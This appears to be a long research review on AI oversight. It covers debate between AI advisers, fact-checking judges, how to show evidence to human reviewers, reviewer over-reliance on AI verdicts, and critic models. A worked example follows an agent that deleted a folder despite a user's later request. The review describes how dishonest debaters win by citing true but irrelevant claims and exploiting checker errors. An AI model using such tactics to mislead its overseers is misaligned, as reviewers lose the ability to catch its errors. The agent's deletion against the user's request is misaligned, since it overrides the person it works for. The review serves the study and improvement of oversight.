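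At first, the AI judges gave the "verified" mark too little weight and sometimes accepted unverified quotations, although their instructions told them not to. Khan and colleagues revised the prompts to reduce these errors. It would be safer to keep unverified quotations away from the judge, so that the result doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction.

These experiments only partly resemble an AI overseer's work. The stories are about 7,000 tokens long, roughly an eighth of the average coding log in the study by Sun and colleagues. The researchers also picked questions that careful readers could answer from the text. In the folder case, part of the answer is in a ticket outside the log, so no quotation from the log can supply it.

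### When a few fact checks made judges worse

A 2026 experiment suggests that letting the judge check a few of the claims built on a quotation can do harm. The reason for such checks is that a quotation can match its source and still mislead.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds, using a page-length description of each world's politics and history. They debated each question three times, with one copy arguing for a wrong answer. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but it could ask a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B whether the description supported a particular claim. This checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

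The table shows how often the dishonest side won:

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

For the larger judge, lost debates rose from 6 out of 318 with no checks to 30 out of 318 with two, which is very unlikely to be chance. For the smaller judge, one check added only nine lost debates, which could easily be chance. The 0% loss rate with 20 checks comes from just 39 debates. If the true rate were still 1.9%, as with no checks, the chance of no losses in 39 debates would be about 48%, so the experiment doesn't establish that 20 checks are better than none.

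The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. One was mistakes by the checker, which preceded about 60% of the larger judge's new errors. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest side look unreliable.

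About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors occurred because it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, got a "yes", and concluded that this side had the better case.

Checker mistakes probably don't explain all of the harm to the larger judge. With two checks, its errors rose from 6 to 30, and between 24 and 30 of those were new, depending on how many of the original 6 it corrected. If checker mistakes caused 60% of the new errors, a perfect checker would have prevented 14 to 18 of them. The dishonest side would still have won about 4% to 5% of the debates, more than twice the rate without checks. This is an estimate, because the experimenter did not rerun the debates with a better checker.

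Another partial explanation is that the larger judge was right in 312 of 318 debates without checks. It knew nothing about the worlds, so the arguments must have revealed the answers. Checks could correct at most 6 verdicts and could turn up to 312 correct ones wrong. A team whose judges start at 60% accuracy has much more to gain from checks.

A small calculation shows why a "yes" should count for little. Suppose 95% of the honest side's claims are true, and 80% of the dishonest side's, since a good liar mostly tells the truth. The judge checks one claim from one side:

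"Yes" favors honesty by 95/80 = 1.2

"No" favors dishonesty by 20/5 = 4

If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, the honest side gets a "no" for 14.5% of its claims and the dishonest side for 28%. The dishonest side's rate is then only 1.9 times the honest side's, down from 4 times. A judge who still treats a "no" as strong evidence will wrongly reject many honest arguments.

Matching quotations exactly avoids the mistake about the dispute, because software doesn't have to interpret the text. It doesn't help with the true but irrelevant claim, though. A "verified" label could mislead a judge in the same way as the checker's "yes".

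### Do the gains come from the procedure or from the quotes?

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human accuracy rose from 60% without help to 88% after a debate. But the unaided judges had read nothing from the story, so any reasonable way of showing them relevant quotations might have helped. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call this the weak baseline problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They add that a single adviser is also a weak comparison, because a judge with one adviser hears only the wrong side half the time, so hearing both sides should work better.

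*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a warning from Kenton and colleagues that verified quotes and private access to the source limit what tests that use them can show about debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage.

A fairer comparison gives the judge one adviser for each answer, without letting the advisers respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports such a test:

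| Questions | One adviser | One adviser per answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single adviser by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing both sides accounted for almost all of the gain on easy questions and 5.3 points of it on hard ones, where the exchange between the two sides accounted for at most 3.7.

When Khan and colleagues removed the arguments and kept the quotations, their AI judges became more accurate, both in debates and with a single adviser. Arguments without quotations gave the worst results. The people in the studies by Parrish and colleagues also did slightly better with quotations alone. So the objection is largely right about where the information comes from, but an opponent still matters because someone has to find the quotations that one side would leave out.

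### Scoring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference:

ASD = log(p_T) − log(p_F)

Here p_T is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that one instead. They belong to two separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. In their example, the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The table compares this adviser with two invented alternatives:

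| Procedure | p_T | p_F | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Single adviser | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Debate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 |

When an adviser lies half of the time, the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.8 if the adviser is honest and 0.4 if it lies. The average is 0.6, the same as for a judge alone. But the ASD is lower with the adviser, because a liar gets three quarters as much belief as an honest adviser, compared with two thirds when the judge ignores the AI. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this makes the unaided judge a fair baseline even when it has less information. Its score represents the result of training an AI to agree with whatever an uninformed person already thinks.

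The researchers tested this on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge scored highest with debate, and scored lower with the single adviser than with no help. The AI systems argued for wrong answers because the researchers told them to, so the results may not carry over to a system that lies without being told to. Some of the AI systems had a calculator that the judge lacked, but there was no hidden text to quote.

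The result in the table depends on using logarithms. For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used another version based on squared errors. As they define it, it simplifies to

2 × (p_T − p_F)

which gives both the judge alone and the single adviser 0.4. For an adviser who argues each side equally often, this version contains exactly the same information as the judge's average belief in the truth.

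Neither version separates the value of the quotations from that of the debate. A procedure that shows good quotations from both sides would score well even if the arguments were worthless. The score is useful for comparing what different procedures would reward in training, but a team deciding whether to include arguments still needs a comparison group that sees the same quotations without them.

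### Choosing a checking budget

Matching quotations against the source takes very little computation, so software should check every one. The review budget should go to checks that take a person or a model real effort, such as reading the surrounding steps, looking for a later step that withdraws the quoted statement, or testing whether a claim follows from its quotation.

With 20 claims, of which one is false, two random checks find the lie 10% of the time and five find it 25% of the time. Such checks can still discourage lying if the penalty is large. When the chance of detection is d, a lie doesn't pay if

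d × penalty > (1 − d) × gain

If 10% of claims are checked, the penalty for a false claim must be more than nine times the gain from it, and if 25% are checked, more than three times. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models random checks of this kind and finds that partial checking can keep claims honest if the receiver also systematically discounts proposals that nobody can verify. But this works only if the AI responds to penalties, for example through training, and if the checker is reliable enough not to punish honest claims.

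In a single case, it makes more sense to check the claims that could change the verdict. Before each check, the judge can write down what they would conclude from a "yes", a "no" and a "not addressed". If all three lead to the same verdict, the check is not worth making. In the folder case, the judge should find out whether the developer later withdrew the request. Whether the agent listed the folder's contents before deleting it matters much less, and a "yes" could make the agent look more trustworthy than it was.

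The checker should return the passage that supports each "yes" or "no", and software should verify that passage too. If the checker has no such passage, the answer should be "not addressed", which by itself counts against neither side. This would have prevented the mistake about the dispute.

Two checks can be worse than none, so a team should test several numbers of checks, including zero, on past cases with known answers. The team needs about 150 cases without a mistake to rule out an error rate above 2% with 95% confidence.

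## Presenting evidence to a human reviewer

A reviewer can have the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict, depending on what else is on the screen. A team has to decide whether to also show the reviewer the AI overseer's verdict, reasons and confidence, and when. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test in *Human-AI Complementarity*, giving people nine different selections from the output of one AI fact-checker.

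### Sending the uncertain cases to people

The task was to judge whether a single sentence was accurate. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It worked in five steps:

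1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence about each claim.
3. It selected verbatim quotes from the search results.
4. It explained whether the evidence supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The system ran 50 times on each sentence. Software discarded the outputs with formatting errors, which left 33 on average, and the most common verdict among these became the AI's verdict. Its confidence was the share of these outputs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs gave the verdict "accurate", the AI's confidence was 61%.

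Workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, judged the same sentences without AI help. Jain and colleagues then let people decide the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and kept the AI's verdict on the rest:

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
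| AI, with a majority of unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with a majority of people who saw its evidence on the 280 | 91.3% |

The combination beat the AI because people did better where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority answer of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, a difference of about 30 correct answers. Judging from these figures, the AI was right about 92% of the time on the other 1,638 sentences, so people would have had little room to improve on it.

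Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. This kind of routing also requires the AI's confidence to track its accuracy, as it did here.

Routing by confidence works less well for missing evidence. In the case of the deleted folder, the overseer can't see the ticket in any of its runs, so it might return "violation" 50 times out of 50, and the case would never reach the reviewer who knows about the ticket. A team that routes by confidence should therefore also send human reviewers the cases where a source the AI can't access could matter.

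### Evidence with and without a verdict

To find out which kind of help works best on the 280 uncertain sentences, Jain and colleagues split workers into ten groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the AI's output, including one group that saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts.

The table gives the average accuracy of individual people for the forms with the clearest figures. I calculated the 45% from the other numbers in its row.

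| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Under-reliance, the share of wrong answers when the AI was right, fell from 29% without help to 21% with quoted evidence and 14% when people also saw the reasoning and verdicts. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts over-relied on it and did about 16 points worse than unaided people, which nearly canceled out the gain. Adding the confidence score gave a similar result. So did showing the verdict and confidence without the evidence, though this did less harm.

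Quoted evidence was the only form that clearly helped when the AI was right and showed no sign of harm when it was wrong. A bare verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, also helped when the AI was right. Both lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, though the drops could be due to chance.

The overall advantage of quoted evidence is less certain than the table suggests. Its improvement over no help had a p-value of 0.023, which misses the threshold of about 0.006 set by a strict correction for nine comparisons. Quoted evidence did significantly better than both the verdict with confidence and the opposing write-ups, but not significantly better than the other forms of help.

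Jain and colleagues also sorted the cases by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was good. An AI can find a quote that settles the question and then misread it. A person who sees only the quote may get the answer right, and this would count as resisting a wrong AI. So the 64.0% doesn't show how people would do with misleading quotes.

The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. Call this share a, and suppose the rates in the table applied to other cases too. The expected accuracy of one person would be:

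Quoted evidence: 79.3% × a + 64% × (1 − a)

Evidence, reasoning and verdicts: 86% × a + 45% × (1 − a)

The fuller display does better once the AI is right in more than about 74% of cases, but above about 76%, simply accepting the AI's verdict does better than using either display. The exact thresholds mean little, because the rates would change on easier cases and several people together do better than one. But the calculation shows why a team should choose its display and routing together. If people receive only cases in which the AI is unsure, they will see many wrong verdicts.

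People over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned them that its information could be misleading and its verdicts could be incorrect. They still did so when Jain and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a bonus, worth an hour's pay, for reaching 80% accuracy. Unaided people did better with the bonus than without it on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people offered the same bonus.

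### When practice removed the benefit

In a later wave, when the same pool of workers had more experience with fact-checking, unaided individuals got 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences right, up from 67.3%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Practice may not explain all of the rise in unaided accuracy, since weaker workers could have dropped out.

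This also casts doubt on the 91.3% in the first table. In that comparison, the people who saw the AI's evidence came from a round open to all previous participants, while the unaided people came from the first round. In the later wave, where both groups had experience, combined accuracy was 90.5% with quoted evidence and 90.3% without help. Much of the apparent gain from evidence may therefore have come from practice.

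All of these people were crowd workers judging single sentences. An engineer who reviews a 400-step log may depend more on the AI to find the evidence, since a web search can't replace reading the log. But an experienced engineer may resemble the practiced workers, who did worse when they saw the AI's verdicts.

### Research that made people more confident in wrong answers

Letting reviewers investigate for themselves may not protect against a wrong verdict because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers and 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

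The freelancers first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasons, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new probability. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a third. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After finishing their research, the freelancers were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, although a wrong answer can contain many true claims.

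Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. The narrow spread in the other groups is what one would expect if people mostly followed GPT-4, since anyone who accepted all its answers would score 75%. But ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers held back the best researchers. The web pages on some questions may also have been misleading whether or not a person had seen GPT-4's answer.

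These people had recorded an estimate before they saw the AI's answer, but this offered little protection, probably because they had almost nothing to base the estimate on. Their first estimates were only slightly better than guesses.

In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results cover only simple procedures and are weak evidence about the prospects of AI-assisted oversight in general. In an earlier experiment, they found that people who first read arguments for both answers did better when the AI was wrong.

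### The same mark with two labels

An AI's verdict still influences reviewers who have complete evidence. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a student's exercise that had already received 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The work deserved 8 in the version where the grade was too harsh and 2 in the version where it was too lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had.

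The teachers then gave their own mark. Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the deserved one, so leaving the 5 unchanged gave a gap of 3 points:

| | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient mark (deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.2 points (14%), and Goulas and colleagues estimate 0.3 points (22%) after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. The difference for the lenient mark could easily be due to chance.

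Since every teacher had the same checklist, missing evidence can't explain the result. The effect is small, though, and its cause is unclear. Goulas and colleagues point to the teachers' belief in the AI's competence, but they asked about this only after the grading, and they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. Every teacher also saw a suggested mark of 5, so the experiment can't show how much the mark itself swayed them, regardless of its label.

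If the pattern carries over to oversight, reviewers may be slower to overturn an AI's verdict of "violation" than a verdict of "acceptable". A team should therefore check for wrong "violation" verdicts and wrong "acceptable" verdicts separately.

### Asking for a first verdict before the evidence

Asking reviewers for a verdict before they see the packet makes disagreements easier to diagnose and lets the team measure whether its display helps. It also gives the reviewer in the folder case a chance to mention the ticket before the overseer's evidence draws their attention elsewhere.

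Giving a first verdict can also make people reluctant to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. This held after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people stuck with their answers more than their accuracy justified. However, the analysis included only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

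People still move toward the AI after reaching a first verdict of their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate on their own and then another after seeing an AI's recommendation. On average they moved 51% of the way toward the AI, so an expert who started at 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would end up at about 50%. Time pressure increased the shift. Moving halfway is sensible if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate and make different errors, but too far if the AI is much worse.

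A reviewer's first verdict is most useful when they already have evidence to judge from. If they have only the agent's summary, answering "cannot tell" saves them from defending a guess later.

### Showing the evidence before the AI's verdict

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reading order with 278 people who rated products from Amazon. Everyone read an AI summary of customer opinions and a set of actual reviews, but in different orders. The summary moved their opinion by an average of 0.89 points on a five-point scale when they read it first and 0.39 points when they read it after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

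This suggests that putting the evidence first can reduce the influence of the AI's summary without reducing the influence of the evidence. But participants gave opinions about products, which have no right answer, so the experiment can't show which order leads to better judgments. Negative summaries also influenced people more than positive ones, especially when the summary came first, which is another reason to watch how reviewers respond to an AI's accusations.

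The Google DeepMind study supports leaving the verdict out, which goes further than delaying it. No group in the study judged the evidence first and then saw the verdict. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a display that shows people the evidence and requires them to give a judgment before they see the AI's verdict and explanation. It is still unclear whether this order makes people better at judging new claims later on their own, because the delayed comparison between displays gave an uncertain result in a study that Trattner uses as an illustration.

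Reading evidence also takes time. In the Google DeepMind study, every form of help slowed people down, and unsorted search results slowed them down the most. A reviewer with two minutes per case may need the verdict to know what the quoted lines are supposed to prove. One compromise is to show the reviewer the question without the answer, for example "Did the user's request still apply when the agent deleted the folder?"

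### Showing the AI's reasons last, or never

An explanation from an AI can make people less likely to read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Everyone saw the verdict and a confidence score and could click to open two evidence documents. People were much more likely to open all the documents when the AI gave no written explanation (83%) than when it gave either of two kinds of explanation (55% and 57%).

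The explanations did not measurably increase over-reliance, though. People accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, and 32% or 39% of the time with one, depending on its type. Some participants also said that the explanations helped them notice errors in the AI's logic. A reviewer who never sees the AI's reasons could not catch errors this way, and would find it harder to tell whether they and the AI disagree because they saw different evidence or because they read the standard differently.

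So a team that wants independent verdicts should hide the reasons, which usually give away the verdict anyway. A team that wants to find the AI's mistakes should show them after the reviewer has judged the evidence. For the folder, the screen could work like this:

1. The reviewer sees the agent's summary and code changes, gives a first verdict or "cannot tell", and lists any outside facts, such as the ticket.
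2. The screen shows the developer's request, the deletion command, their dates, and the evidence pointing the other way. The reviewer gives a second verdict.
3. The overseer's verdict appears, with its reasons behind a button. The reviewer may change the verdict but has to name the fact or argument that changed it.

The team should store all three verdicts. If it wants an independent human judgment, it should use the second, because the third may reflect deference to the AI. No study has tested this exact sequence, and collecting three verdicts per case takes time, so the sequence makes most sense for disputed cases and a random sample of the others.

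### How to notice that a layout has stopped working

Agreement between reviewers and the AI is easy to track, but it can rise while accuracy falls. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes that a team can count when it knows the reviewer's first verdict, the AI's verdict and the right answer. If only the AI was right, the reviewer can switch correctly or fail to switch. If only the reviewer was right, the reviewer can hold firm or switch by mistake. The count excludes cases in which both agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the AI had any influence.

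Suppose a team looks at 200 disagreements with known answers in January and another 200 in June:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer switched when the AI was right (of 120) | 90 | 108 |
| Reviewer switched when the AI was wrong (of 80) | 20 | 56 |
| Final verdicts that match the AI | 55% | 82% |
| Final verdicts that are correct | 75% | 66% |

The reviewers had largely stopped catching the AI's errors, but a manager who saw only the third row might conclude that the reviewers and the AI were working together better.

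These counts don't show whether the layout caused the change. To find out, the team should randomly assign cases with known answers to the current layout, an evidence-only layout or no AI help, and compare accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. Reliably detecting a drop as large as the one in the Google DeepMind study, from 61.5% to 45%, takes about 140 judgments per layout on cases the AI got wrong. Detecting a five-point drop takes about 1,500. If the AI is wrong in 8% of cases, getting 140 such cases requires a pool of about 1,750, so the team should save every confirmed AI error for these tests.

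The comparison should also include the accuracy of simply accepting the AI's verdict. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer and doing their research, but they did no better than the AI alone. Comparing their final answers only with their first guesses would have made the procedure look successful.

Reviewers can't reliably report how much the AI sways them. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. How often reviewers open the evidence is a better warning sign, because software can record it for every case. If they go from opening it in 80% of cases to 50%, they may be relying on the AI's verdict or may have learned which cases are easy. Measuring their accuracy on known AI errors can distinguish between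 these explanations.

The team should repeat the test without AI help every few months, since a layout that at first helped workers in the Google DeepMind study later stopped helping them. Trattner calls the difference in accuracy with and without the AI the tool-removal cost. If it is near zero, the help adds almost nothing, and the team can drop it to save reviewers' time. A large difference doesn't prove that reviewers have lost skill, because the AI may simply be very useful. To test for lost skill, the team would have to let some reviewers practice without the AI, then compare both groups on new cases without AI help.

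## Having a second AI contest the evidence

A critic, a second AI system whose job is to find faults in the overseer's case, can search the same record and add what the evidence packet leaves out. It can also narrow a dispute about hundreds of steps to one claim that the reviewer has time to check.

### The folder case with two sides

Suppose one AI system defends the agent that deleted the folder and another acts as the critic. Both can search the log, and the defender can also search the team's task tracker. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent handled the cleanup correctly, and at first the answer could depend on any of the 400 steps.

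The defender first quotes the instruction to remove everything the test created and the listing of the folder's contents, which both favor the agent. The critic answers with step 6, the request to keep the folder. The defender can't dispute this quote, so it cites the ticket. The critic then points out that the request is three days newer than the ticket.

Both sides now accept all the quotes. The remaining questions are whether the developer withdrew the request before the agent deleted the folder, and whether an agent may rely on a ticket after the user has asked for the opposite.

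The defender can answer the first question by searching the log, and it has a reason to do so because finding a withdrawal would win the case. If it finds none, the critic's claim that there was no withdrawal becomes more credible, although two copies of the same model could overlook the same message. The second question is about the standard, so more evidence will not settle it.

The exchange works only because at least one of the AIs could open the tracker. If neither could, the reviewer would still have to supply the ticket.

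### When the judge can see the whole task

In the debates about stories hidden from the judge, much of the benefit came from the passages the debaters quoted. To measure what an opponent adds beyond those passages, researchers have to show the judge everything the debaters see.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both arrangements with models that are now long out of date. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths judged. In three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included math, logic and science questions, the judge had the same material as the debaters.

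When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with a debate than without one, though reading the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, debate somewhat improved GPT-3.5's accuracy on the text-only tasks (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. The weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse with a debate than when they answered directly.

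Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI defended the answer it would have given itself, as a real system would. With an opponent arguing against that answer, judges noticed much more often when it was wrong, but accepted it a little less often when it was right. An opponent is therefore more useful when the AI is often wrong.

The judges' mistakes suggest why debate helped so little. Of 12 wrong verdicts on logic puzzles, 11 came from the judge's own errors in logic. The losing side had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge did not use that information.

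### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues studied this problem with newer models. A proposer solves a task and defends its solution. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees and explains why. Neither model has to argue for an answer it considers wrong. A weaker model, which sees the whole task and the solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

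The tasks were 976 programming problems, where a correct solution passes hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the answer has to match a hidden grid exactly. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For solutions the judge calls incorrect, F1 is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for solutions the judge calls correct. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

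The table shows how many points the critic added, and how often the judge did checks of its own before reaching a correct verdict, first without and then with a critic:

| Critic and judge | Task | Gain (95% interval) | Judge did its own checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
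| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. All the critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but in the last two pairings the judge alone was about as good at checking as the critic.

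The judge does not need to be able to solve the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own but still gained 14 points.

Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 18.3% of tasks without a critic and 8.3% with one, and it rarely rejected a right solution either way.

The two conditions are still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one fails. The checking rates come from an AI model that labeled the transcripts, and no person verified its labels.

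In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so a team could have obtained nearly the same labels from the critic alone. The main reason to keep a judge is that a critic may be biased or dishonest, but the experiment did not include critics that tried to mislead.

The critics also missed many faults. Based on the reported counts, they objected to between 47% and 78% of the wrong solutions, depending on the pairing. A lack of objections is therefore only weak evidence that a packet is complete.

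### One claim to check

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal attribute the successes to the critic replacing a hard judgment about the whole solution with a small claim that the judge can test.

In one programming task, the solution had to build a tree, a branching structure of n points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The program rejected a total only if it was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. A tree with three points, for example, has a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Without a critic, the judge checked the task's sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

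An equally specific objection failed with gpt-oss. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input 0, and the critic said that this input would fail. The judge wrote a table of checks that wrongly gave the program a special rule for 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Running the program on that one input would have exposed the mistake. If ordinary software can test a critic's claim, it should do so before the judge gives a verdict.

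A contest can also go wrong when the standard is unclear. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the failing solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. They traced much of this to the benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its test required one day fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions, and the judge accepted their solutions, which then failed the test. A later review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

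### Why one critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores did not differ significantly. Once the judge had a good objection and had checked it, more argument rarely changed the verdict. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

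A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. Judging a logic puzzle with the Gemini models cost about $0.06 with the solution alone, $0.13 with one critique and $0.49 with a full debate.

Extra text and computing time don't seem to explain the benefit of a critic. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues added a second proposer, with its own solution and defense, instead of a critic. The score barely changed for the larger Qwen judge and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

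How much a critique adds depends on how well the judge does alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, the researchers tried a stronger judge, and also removed instructions that told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests. The scores were:

| Judge and instructions | Proposer only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, skeptical | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
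| Qwen3.5-122B, skeptical | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

The judge's score with a critic hardly changed, while its score without one rose enough that the remaining difference could be due to chance. About half of the 14-point gain in the first row came from instructions that made the unaided judge worse. A team should therefore improve the judge's instructions before adding a critic.

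In these tasks, the proposer and the critic had the same material, so the critic could state the decisive objection at once. But in the folder case, the ticket appears only in the defender's reply, so a reviewer who stopped after the critic's quote from step 6 would have a one-sided view of the evidence. If each side can search a source the other can't, the procedure should allow at least one reply.

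### What happens with human judges

All of these judges were AI models. In the Google DeepMind study, seeing two opposing write-ups did not help people, but neither side could respond to the other.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested full debates with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, for example claims about how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking the claims against scientific articles.

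GPT-4o argued either both sides or, as a single adviser, one side that was wrong about half the time. It had reference sources and cited them, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after:

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Skeptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
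| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

The 10-point difference between the final scores is statistically significant overall, but not among the skeptical judges alone. Debate mostly protected judges who were already right. Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong answers in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser.

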